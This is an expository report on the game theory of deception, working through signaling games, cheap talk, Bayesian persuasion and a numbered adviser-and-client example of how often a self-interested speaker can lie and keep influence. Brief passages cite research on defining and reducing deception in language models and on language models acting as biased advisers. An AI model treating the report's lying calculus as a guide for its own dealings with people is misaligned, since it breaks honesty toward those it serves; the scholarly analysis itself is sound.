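# Deception as a strategy for self-interested agents: when lying pays and why consistent liars lose influence

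## What is a lie, and when can one work?

Deception is the use of words or actions to give someone a less accurate picture of the world than they could have had. People, firms, states and animals all do it. Anyone who explains communication by self-interest must also explain why people would listen to a speaker they know has reason to lie. A lie works only if somebody believes it, and an agent that lies whenever a lie would help may soon find that nobody does. An agent can keep its influence if it lies only rarely, when the gain outweighs the credibility at risk.

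Game theory, the mathematical study of interaction among self-interested agents, makes this argument exact. It does so through signaling games, in which one party knows something and another must draw conclusions from what the first says or does. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the earliest work to Michael Spence's model of education as a signal of ability to employers and Amotz Zahavi's account of animal signaling. Researchers worked out the formal theory in the 1980s and have since applied it to advertising, bargaining, finance and politics.

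### Lying and deceiving

"Lying" and "deceiving" overlap in everyday speech, but the argument depends on separating them. The economist Joel Sobel does this in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), where he defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Identifying a lie therefore requires knowing what the words mean and what the speaker believes, but not how the listener will react or whether the statement is actually false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses an example from a Jean-Paul Sartre story, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there and the guards catch him, so the prisoner's statement was true, but he still lied.

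Many philosophers also require that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Sobel leaves intention out, and accepts the odd result that ironic remarks usually count as lies. He finds some support in a 1981 experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected what readers called a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four stories that readers most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker thought the statement was false. The dispute matters little here, because a man who praises a project he knows is bad in order to get money for it lies under either definition.

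Deception, by contrast, depends on the listener's beliefs. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent. When there are only two possibilities, such as a project being good or bad, this means that another available message would have led the listener to give the truth a higher probability. When there are more than two, the beliefs that follow a deceptive message must be a mixture of the beliefs the better message would have produced and beliefs that give the truth zero probability.

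A true statement can pass the first test and fail the second. In an example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but if John concludes that she has not seen Valentino this week, she has deceived him, because she could have said "yes" and left him better informed.

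Conversely, a lie can fail to deceive. Eilat and Neeman (2022), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, give the example of Alice telling Bob that it is midnight while they stand outdoors at midday. She has lied, but Bob's belief about the time does not change. Sellers' lies about the quality of their goods also deceive no one if every seller exaggerates and every buyer knows by how much, because buyers subtract the exaggeration and estimate the quality correctly.

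Sobel concludes from his definition that nobody can deceive a listener who ignores the message. If her beliefs are the same whatever the speaker says, no message leaves her worse informed than another would have. A would-be deceiver therefore has a reason to be worth listening to.

To decide whether a speaker has deceived a listener, Sobel compares her beliefs with the truth. Eilat and Neeman compare them with what she was entitled to expect, so a speaker deceives only when he departs from the pattern of speech she has already allowed for. Suppose a listener knows that a speaker sometimes calls bad projects good, but still thinks his advice is worth following. When he next praises a bad project, he deceives her by Sobel's standard but not by Eilat and Neeman's. Their standard suits a study of what a conscientious speaker loses by breaking a norm. Sobel's is better for studying when lies work,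 because it recognizes that a listener can be deceived about a particular project even if she understands the speaker's habits perfectly and is right about him on average. This report uses "deception" in Sobel's sense from here on.

Neither definition was written with machine learning in mind. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues, formally defines deception for learning agents. The definition draws on the philosophical literature and applies to games represented as structures of cause and effect. The paper derives criteria for spotting deception in the graph of such a game, and uses them in experiments to reduce deception in language models and in agents trained by reward.

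### The adviser example

One small example will carry most of the reasoning. A client has to decide whether to fund a project. Projects are good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7, and she cannot tell which kind she has in front of her. Her adviser can. He speaks, and then she decides. In the vocabulary of signaling games he is the *sender*, the party who knows something and speaks, and she is the *receiver*, the party who hears the message and acts on it. Their payoffs are these:

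| | Client funds the project | Client does not fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Good project (probability 0.3) | Adviser 1, client +1 | Adviser 0, client 0 |
| Bad project (probability 0.7) | Adviser 1, client −1 | Adviser 0, client 0 |

The adviser wants every project funded, but the client wants to fund only the good ones. They disagree only about the bad projects, which are the majority.

His advice is *cheap talk*: it costs him nothing to give, it binds nobody, and the client cannot check it at the time.

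Without advice, she funds nothing, because funding a project at random earns her 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average and declining earns her 0. If she thinks a project is good with probability p, funding it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to her. She therefore funds a project whenever she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good, following the usual convention that she funds when she is indifferent. If she could see which projects were good, she would fund only those and earn 0.3, averaged over all projects. She has a reason to listen to advice because it could be worth up to that much to her.

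The numbers follow a well-known example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, and a judge starts out thinking the defendant guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits. Unlike the adviser, who is free to lie, the prosecutor can choose what to investigate but must by law report the full result honestly.

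A *self-interested* agent, such as the adviser, acts on its own ranking of how the world might turn out. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that such an agent need not wish to harm others or care only about itself. A number, its payoff or utility, measures how much it likes each outcome, and under uncertainty it chooses whatever gives the highest payoff on average. The adviser may sincerely believe that every project deserves a chance. He bears the client no malice, but her loss on a bad project does not enter his payoff. An adviser who cared about her losses would also be self-interested in this sense, but his payoffs in the table would be different.

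### How a message changes a belief

To know what the client will do after hearing the adviser, one has to know what she will then believe. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a message m it reads:

P(good | m) = P(m | good) × 0.3 / [P(m | good) × 0.3 + P(m | bad) × 0.7]

Here P(m | good) is the probability of hearing m when the project is good, and P(m | bad) is the probability of hearing it when the project is bad. The fraction is the probability that the project is good and m is heard, divided by the total probability of hearing m.

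The rule is easiest to see with a source that has no motives, such as an engineering test. Suppose the test passes every good project and, by mistake, one bad project in five. Of 100 projects, 30 are good and all of them pass; 70 are bad and 14 of those pass. A pass therefore comes from a good project in 30 cases out of 44. When a project passes, the client should raise her probability that it is good from 30% to about 68%, and she funds it. Suppose instead that a sloppier test passes half of the bad projects. Then 35 bad projects pass along with the 30 good ones, so a pass comes from a good project in 30 cases out of 65. Her probability still rises, but only to about 46%, which is not enough for her to fund the project.

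Those two results show the difference between *credibility* and *influence*. Credibility is how much a sender's messages change a receiver's beliefs, and influence is how much they change what the receiver does. An adviser whose praise was exactly as informative as the sloppy test would have some credibility but no influence. In this example, the client would fund nothing without advice, so the adviser's influence is the share of projects she funds.

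A human adviser chooses P(m | good) and P(m | bad), which for an instrument would be error rates. How the client interprets "this one is good" depends on how likely he would have been to say the same of a bad project, and she can't tell that from the words alone. She needs a belief about his *strategy*, the rule that determines what he says in each case, and he needs a belief about hers, the rule that determines what she does after each thing he might say.

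Game theorists handle this mutual dependence with the idea of an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. In Sobel's definition for signaling games, the sender uses only messages that are best for him given how the receiver responds, and the receiver takes only actions that are best for her given her beliefs. She forms those beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the starting probabilities and the sender's actual strategy. This last requirement rules out a client who goes on trusting an adviser more than his conduct warrants. Real clients sometimes do this, and a liar can profit from it, but an argument about whether lying pays should not depend on clients never learning.

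### One lie and a policy of lying

Suppose that the project is bad and that the client will fund it if the adviser calls it good. The adviser earns 0 if he tells the truth and 1 if he lies, so the lie pays. The same is true for every bad project he sees, as long as the client's trust stays fixed. But her trust depends on how he behaves in general. If she knows that he praises every project, she learns nothing from his praise, so a policy of lying may not pay even though each lie would pay if her trust didn't change.

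The policy matters even if the two meet only once, because the client has to consider what an adviser in his position would say about a bad project. It matters more when they meet repeatedly and she finds out afterwards how each project turned out. Actions then affect future situations as well as the present one, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*. A player who is patient enough may base his choice on those later effects.

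The standard measure of patience is the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away is multiplied by δ², and so on. If an adviser expects to earn 1 from a client in every round forever, starting now, the total is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) to him. That is 10 when δ = 0.9 and 2 when δ = 0.5. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, give two equivalent interpretations of δ. The adviser may be impatient, or he may care about the future as much as the present but face a chance of 1 − δ in each round that the relationship ends. An adviser with δ = 0.5 could therefore be perfectly patient but have a 50% chance of losing the client each round.

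A lie puts some of that future income at risk, and how much depends on what the client concludes if she catches him. Adding up the gains from many single lies, each calculated as though she still believed him, leaves out this potential loss.

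## Why does a habitual liar lose influence when a selective liar keeps it?

The more often an adviser would praise a bad project, the less his praise is worth to the client, so an adviser who lies more can end up with less influence. The argument has six steps:

1. A message benefits the sender only if it changes what the receiver does.
2. It changes what she does only if it moves her belief far enough.
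3. How far it moves her belief depends on how likely he would have been to send it if it were false.
4. Lying more often therefore has two effects. It wins some cases that the truth would have lost, and it makes every message of that kind less convincing, including the true ones.
5. A *habitual liar*, who says whatever suits him regardless of the facts, sends the same message in every case. The message tells the receiver nothing, so she acts as though he had not spoken.
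6. A *selective liar*, who tells the truth except when a lie gains more than he expects it to cost in future credibility, sends the message more often when it is true than when it is false. If the difference is large enough, she acts on the message, and his lies work along with his true statements.

All this supposes that the receiver knows, or comes to know, roughly how often the sender lies.

### How much can the adviser lie?

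Suppose the adviser praises every good project and a share q of the bad ones. Out of 100 projects he praises 30 good ones and 70q bad ones, so by Bayes' rule the client's belief after hearing praise is

P(good | praise) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

She funds a praised project if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7q to be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. Up to that limit, she funds everything he praises and his influence is 0.3 + 0.7q, but above it she funds nothing.

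| Share of bad projects he praises (q) | Her belief after praise | Share of projects she funds (his influence) | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3/7 | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

At q = 3/7, the adviser gets twice as many projects funded as an honest adviser would. The client knows that half of his praise is false, but she still funds the projects he praises because the gains from the good ones exactly offset the losses from the bad ones. She ends up no better off than if she had never met him. Since she is indifferent, she might also refuse to fund them. The adviser could avoid that risk by keeping q slightly below 3/7, and he would still get almost as many projects funded.

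Whatever he says, he cannot get more than 0.6 of projects funded. The client's beliefs after each thing he might say must average to the 0.3 she started with, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. If she funds a share f of projects and thinks each of them at least 50% likely to be good, those projects contribute at least 0.5f to the average. So 0.5f cannot exceed 0.3, and f cannot exceed 0.6.

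Their prosecutor reaches the same figure. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of them all. Two features of this solution hold much more widely. When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the investigation never clears a guilty one. When she convicts, she is only just convinced enough to do so, because if the evidence were any stronger, the prosecutor could weaken it and win more convictions.

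The prosecutor can do this because he chooses the investigation publicly and must then report what it finds. For the adviser, 0.6 is the *commitment payoff*, the most he would get if he could bind himself in advance to a rule for when to tell the truth.

### A cliff or a slope

In the table, the adviser's influence doubles as he praises more bad projects. It is close to its maximum when he praises 42% of them, but falls to zero at 44%. The drop is sudden because there is only one client, with one threshold.

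Suppose instead that he addresses many clients, whose thresholds are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. They all follow his praise as long as it leaves them at least 60% confident, so he can praise 2/7 of the bad projects, which gives him an influence of 0.5. If he lies more, he loses the most cautious clients first. At q = 3/7, only half of them still listen and his influence is 0.3, the same as if he had been honest. His influence reaches zero at about q = 0.64. With a varied audience, his best lying rate is lower, but he loses less influence if he misjudges it.

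People in real audiences probably differ in how much evidence they need before they are persuaded. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), students played a laboratory game very similar to the adviser example. Most receivers behaved as if they each had a personal threshold, and because the thresholds differed, the average response rose smoothly with the strength of the evidence.

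The same arithmetic applies when a client cannot tell one adviser from another. If a share q of advisers are habitual liars and the rest are honest, she hears praise for every good project and for a share q of the bad ones. Once q exceeds 3/7, she ignores the honest advisers too. In a 2023 article for Econlib, Pierre Lemieux describes the same effect in a whole society. He argues that when the number of liars passes a critical point, people have no reason to tell the truth because nobody will believe them.

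### Two kinds of consistent liar

The habitual liar in the adviser example praises every project, so q = 1. His praise is true 30% of the time, but it doesn't help the client tell good projects from bad ones.

Lemieux's example of a known liar is Alex Murdaugh, a former part-time prosecutor tried in South Carolina for the murder of his wife and son. Murdaugh told the jurors that he had lied to dozens of people, hundreds of times, but would not lie to them about the killings, and they convicted him. The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Guilty and innocent defendants both have reason to deny the charge, so a denial counts for little even from a defendant with no history of lying.

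An adviser who calls every good project bad and every bad project good lies more often than the habitual liar, since all hundred of his statements are false. But once the client knows he does this, she can tell from his statements whether each project is good. She funds the projects he condemns and earns 0.3, the same as she would with an honest adviser.

Sobel proves a general version of this for cheap talk. If a sender swaps his messages around and the receiver swaps her interpretations to match, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium, so whatever a sender can achieve by talking, he can also achieve while speaking dishonestly. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on the same kind of game, describes a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. Within the model, what a child can learn from "dog" depends only on when the speaker says it.

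A listener can learn the truth by inverting a liar's claims only if the liar follows a fixed rule and the listener knows it. When the only possibilities are "good" and "bad", ruling out one leaves the other. But if a client asks which one of ten projects is sound, and the liar names one of the nine unsound ones at random, she can rule out only that one.

A self-interested adviser wouldn't keep contradicting the truth either. Once the client started funding whatever the adviser condemned, the adviser would condemn everything and become a habitual liar again. So self-interest doesn't produce this second kind of liar, at least in the adviser's position. But the example still shows that influence depends on whether a sender's messages vary with the facts, and that messages can vary with the facts without being true.

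### Why the best lying rate is hard to keep

Knowing that q = 3/7 is best does not enable the adviser to stick to it, because every lie still benefits him while the client trusts him. The rule requires him to condemn 40 of every 70 bad projects, and each time he gives up a payoff he could have had by lying.

The client can follow this reasoning as well as the adviser can. If they will never deal with each other again and nothing binds him to tell the truth, she expects him to praise every project, so she ignores him. Neither a lower rate of lying nor complete honesty is stable, because as long as his praise influences her, he will use it for every project, and it will then stop influencing her.

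In an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, people gave receivers useful information when they had to choose how to report before seeing the facts, but the same people gave almost none when they could choose afterwards. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender first announced a rule for what to report for each colour. In one version of the game, the sender then saw the ball and could privately revise the rule, and there was a 20% chance that the revised rule would produce the message. Fréchette and colleagues scored each rule from 0 to 1 by how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses would track the ball's colour. The announced rules averaged 0.43 and the revised ones 0.02.

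An adviser who lies whenever it benefits him now will be a habitual liar, because every bad project offers him an immediate gain for praising it. The case for selective lying holds only if he subtracts the credibility he expects to lose from the benefit of each lie.

Weighing each lie's gain against its cost in future income makes the most difference when some lies are worth more than others. Suppose one bad project in ten would pay the adviser 20 if the client funded it, the other bad projects would pay him 1, and each lie costs him 5 in expected future income. He then lies about only the one that pays 20. When he praises a project, the client is 81% confident that it is good, and she keeps listening. If six bad projects in ten paid him 20, the same comparison would lead him to lie about all six, and she would have no reason to listen. An agent who weighs every lie correctly can therefore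 still be useless as a source if large temptations come up often enough.

A binding rule could also hold him to q = 3/7 without covering everything he says. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) examines the case where the receiver can observe only the overall mix of messages. Suppose the client can hold the adviser to praising exactly 60 projects in every 100. He earns 60 whichever ones he picks, so he neither gains nor loses by swapping a good project for a bad one. The quota therefore removes his reason to cheat but doesn't give him a reason to be accurate. It works because he cares only about how many projects she funds. When a sender's payoff also depends on the facts, a fixed mix may not help. In the used-goods market that Lin and Liu study, the seller cannot credibly reveal anything useful, though he would reveal everything if he could bind himself.

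Evidence that the adviser can hide but not fake can also substitute for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies an adviser who privately runs tests and shows the receiver only the results he likes. The receiver does not know how many tests the adviser was able to run. The adviser can still earn the full commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence in a way the adviser would like no better than the outcomes he is aiming for.

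To apply this method to the adviser example, suppose he can always run one test, and after each test has a 50% chance of being able to run another. He chooses a test that passes every good project and 3 in 11 of the bad ones, runs it as often as he can, and shows the client a pass if he gets one. Because he has several tries, he ends up with a pass for exactly 3/7 of the bad projects. When he shows a pass, the client allows for the failures he may have hidden and still funds the project. He has to use a stricter test than he would need if she could see that he ran it only once.

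According to *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender's wish to keep a good public record can substitute for a binding rule under some conditions.

### How a little doubt can cost a lot

Few rules are completely binding. For example, a company can pressure its auditors, or a government its statisticians. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, ask how much influence a sender keeps when people suspect that it sometimes applies such pressure.

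In the paper's main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it is at least 75% confident that the economy is good. It invests nothing if it is at least 75% confident that the economy is bad, and otherwise it makes a small investment, worth 1. The leader commissions a report from the central bank under publicly announced rules. With some probability the bank resists pressure and follows those rules. Otherwise the leader chooses what the report says, and the firm cannot tell which has happened.

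If the bank always resists, the leader earns 1.5 on average. If it resists two times in three, she still earns about 1.33. If it resists any less often, she earns 1, the same as with no report. At two in three, her best plan is to have the bank's official report be completely truthful. The firm then hears good news whenever the economy is good and one time in three when it is bad, so good news makes it exactly 75% confident that the economy is good. With any more interference, even a completely truthful official report cannot make the firm confident enough for a large investment.

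Lipnowski and colleagues call the probability that the bank resists its "credibility". In the adviser example, credibility is the chance that the adviser's rule holds; when it doesn't, he praises the project regardless. If the rule holds 80% of the time, he can still reach an influence of 0.6 by adopting a stricter rule that praises only 2/7 of bad projects, because the lapses raise the share he praises overall to 3/7. If it holds 4/7 of the time (about 57.1%), the rule has to be completely honest. Below that, the lapses alone exceed what the client will tolerate, so his influence falls from 0.6 to zero when the chance that his rule holds slips from 58% to 57%.

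Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse occurs in any situation with finitely many states and actions, at some starting belief and some level of reliability, unless the sender has nothing to gain from being able to commit. They also show that it rarely occurs as soon as reliability falls below 100%, so a nearly reliable sender usually keeps nearly all his influence. The exception is a receiver who must be certain before doing what the sender most wants. In a version of the example from an earlier draft by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), the firm will make a very large investment, worth 10 to the leader, only if it is sure that the economy is good. The smallest doubt about the bank's reliability then cuts the leader's average payoff from 5 to 1.5, the most she could earn without that investment.

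Fréchette and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though they are too coarse to locate a sudden drop in influence. In theory, the critical reliability in their game was 50%. On the same 0-to-1 scale, senders' messages scored 0.34 when the announced rule always held, 0.33 when it held 80% of the time and 0.00 when it held 20% of the time. Theory predicted 0.5 for the first two. Some senders seem never to have understood how a binding rule could help them, and chose the same uninformative messages they would have sent without one.

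Doubt can also help the receiver. In the central bank example, the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when the probability that the bank resists falls from 1 to 2/3, because the leader must release more bad news to keep her good news believable. The adviser's client gets no such benefit, because the adviser adjusts his rule to leave her exactly indifferent for as long as she listens.

A sender who could choose when to be reliable would choose the cases in which the truth hurts him. Lipnowski and colleagues reach this conclusion for a sender addressing a large public whose members have different thresholds. The adviser will praise a good project without any rule, so a rule that binds him only when the project is bad is worth as much to him as a rule that always binds him.

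## When can a self-interested speaker be believed in a single exchange?

The adviser cannot influence the client without a binding rule or future dealings with her. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) proves that this is true of any sender who wants the same thing from the receiver regardless of the facts.

People sometimes get useful information from strangers who have something to gain, but only when something in the situation makes a speaker with good news choose a different message from a speaker with bad news.

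### Shared interests

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds with the right act, neither can gain by changing. The signals inform the receiver even though they had no meaning beforehand and nobody punishes a false one.

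Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who is applying to Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. She would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it is low. She tells Rayco her ability, and it believes her because lying would only get her the job that suits her less.

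Talk can fail even here, because if Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in a case like Sally's, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

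If the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability is no more credible than the adviser's praise. Some concern for the client would not make the adviser's praise credible. Suppose he gains 1 when she funds a project, she loses 1 if the project is bad, and he feels half of her loss as his own. Funding a bad project is still worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to him, so he still wants it funded and she still ignores him. His praise becomes credible only when he feels her loss in full.

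A speaker who agrees with the listener about the decision may still withhold what she knows if that knowledge is what makes her valuable. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Both she and Rayco want her to do the right task, but she would most like Rayco to hire her as a highly paid manager and let her choose the task. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks, which no English speaker would do.

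People on opposite sides of a bargain can sometimes inform each other. Sobel points out that informative cheap talk requires only that senders who know different things want different responses. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. A patient seller could list at a round price just as easily, but doesn't want the lower offers that follow.

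### Partly shared interests

When the decision is a matter of degree, a sender and receiver who only partly agree can still communicate, though not precisely. Suppose the client has decided to fund a project and must choose how much to spend. The right amount, which only the adviser knows, is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million. The client wants to spend exactly that amount, and the adviser wants her to spend $50,000 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what that person wanted her to spend. In millions of dollars, the adviser's bias, b, is 1/20. This is the standard example of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

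The adviser can't be believed if he gives an exact figure. If his listener took the figure at face value, he would add 0.05 to it. If she subtracted 0.05, he would add 0.1, and so on without end. But Farrell and Rabin point out that this rules out only precise claims. If the adviser can say only "low", "medium" or "high", even the smallest exaggeration may be too large to benefit him.

Suppose the messages "low" and "medium" meet at an amount t. The client responds to each message by spending the midpoint of its interval, which is her best guess. When the right amount is exactly t, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages; otherwise he would use one of them in more cases. The amount he wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length R, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + R/2, and the point halfway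 between them is t + (R − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives R − L = 4b, so each interval is 4b (here 0.2) longer than the one below it.

Three intervals of lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 if L is about 0.133:

| Message | The right amount is between | The client spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

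Suppose the right amount for her to spend is 0.4, but the adviser would like her to spend 0.45. Saying "medium" would lead her to spend 0.3, and saying "high" would lead her to spend 0.733. The first is closer to what he wants, so he truthfully says "medium". A fourth message is impossible because the second, third and fourth intervals would be wider than the first by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the whole range. He is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so the high message is the vaguest, and she can estimate the amount more precisely from a low one.

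As the bias grows, the intervals lengthen faster and fewer of them fit. N messages are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), which gives limits of 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive the client's average squared error with N messages, which is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Its square root gives her typical error:

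| Adviser's bias | Most messages possible | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $126,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $176,000 |
| $200,000 | 2 | $247,000 |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | $289,000 |

When the speaker has only one message, the listener learns nothing and spends $500,000 every time. This happens at a bias of 1/4. Suppose he has two messages and uses the lower one only when the right amount is close to zero. She spends almost nothing after the lower message and about $500,000 after the higher one. But even when the right amount is zero, he wants her to spend at least $250,000, which is at least as close to $500,000 as it is to nothing. He therefore never has a reason to use the lower message.

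The loss of precision is much larger than the disagreement that causes it, and it hurts the adviser too. If he could commit to stating the exact figure, she would always spend $50,000 less than he wants. With three messages, the typical gap between what he wants and what she spends is about $136,000.

Crawford and Sobel show that the same pattern of intervals arises under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

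A speaker's bias can also depend on the facts she is reporting. In Jain and Roy's example, a regional manager advising headquarters on how much capacity to build wants a larger expansion than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. If a public study fully revealed future demand, she could credibly make five distinctions about local conditions when demand was weak and none when it was strong.

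The equilibrium limits how much a receiver can learn from a sender who exploits her trust whenever he can, but a real sender may not do so. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders. The models typically reported the right amount plus their own bias rather than giving vague answers, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. At a bias of 0.12, messages from seven of the models scored an average of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is full information, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, models built for reasoning stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they could at least partly carry out the strategic answer but did not use it unprompted.

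### Statements of intention

A speaker may also say what she will do, and being believed may change her incentives. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by doing what she said.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't mind which of three good restaurants they choose. If Susan says "I'm off to the second one", Roberto can believe her. She has no reason to say it if she is going elsewhere, and if he believes her he will go there, so she will want to go there too. A promise to work hard is not credible in a prisoner's dilemma where each player can work hard or slack. Each player wants the other to work hard, and so has a reason to make the promise even when planning to slack.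 Each also does better by slacking whatever the other does, and so has no reason to keep the promise even if it is believed.

The stag hunt passes one test and fails the other. Artemis and Calliope must each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes two people, or rabbits. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
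| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says "I'll hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, both will hunt stag, because Artemis then earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But if Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she earns 8 without competition for rabbits and only 7 with it. She would make the same promise either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) and concluded that the promise conveys no information. Calliope has good reason for caution, since hunting stag is her better choice only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will join her.

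Farrell and Rabin took the objection seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using three sets of payoffs, one of which was the table above multiplied by ten. One player in each pair sent a written message, and then both chose. After a message equivalent to "I'll hunt stag", both players hunted stag in 282 of 315 cases (89.5%). Without messages, both did so in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises, so the students were not simply keeping their word out of habit in the stag hunt.

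When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, play was less predictable and closer to what Aumann expected. A sender who has not yet chosen can still make her message true, and she will want to if the listener believes it. Once she has chosen, only she knows her move, just as only the adviser knows the project's quality, and she wants the listener to believe she chose stag, whether or not she did.

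Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found stronger support for Aumann in a game where both players sent messages at once. According to figures that Charness reports from an earlier version, players announced the equivalent of stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. They chose it 19% of the time when they could not communicate. Calliope would have needed the same 7/8 confidence in their game, so a difference in risk does not explain why messages worked less well. Stating an intention can help when the statement is self-committing, but how much depends on details that the two tests leave out.

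### Signals that cost a liar more

A speaker whose word alone is not believed can sometimes show he is honest by doing something that would leave him worse off if he were lying. Suppose the adviser gains 1 when a project is funded and can offer the client a warranty against failure. Good projects seldom fail, so the warranty costs him an average of 0.2 on a good project and 1.5 on a bad one. He therefore offers it only on good projects, and the client can safely fund any project that comes with one. If the warranty cost him 0.8 on a bad project, he would offer it on every project and she would learn nothing from it, even though it would still cost a liar four times as much as an honest adviser. A signal like this is credible only if it costs a liar more than he gains from being believed, and costs an honest speaker less than that gain.

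In Michael Spence's model of education, able workers find it easier to earn a degree than less able workers. Some level of education may therefore be worth the trouble only for able workers, so employers can infer ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. Amotz Zahavi applied the same reasoning to animals. Very large antlers are a burden to any deer, but a strong deer can survive with them, so they are evidence of its strength.

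In the standard model, honest senders of every type except the lowest gain this credibility by signaling more than they would if receivers could see the truth. The amount doesn't depend on how common the low types are. For example, able workers need the same education to stand out whether one worker in a thousand is less able or half of them are. Sobel regards this as an unreasonable feature of the model, and suggests that when low types are very rare, an equilibrium in which no one signals may be more plausible.

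Wasting money can be a credible signal even if it costs every sender the same, because senders may differ in how much they gain from being believed. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* examines this possibility in Crawford and Sobel's game. Wasting money wouldn't help the adviser in the yes-or-no decision, since he gains 1 from funding whether the project is good or bad.

### Checkable claims

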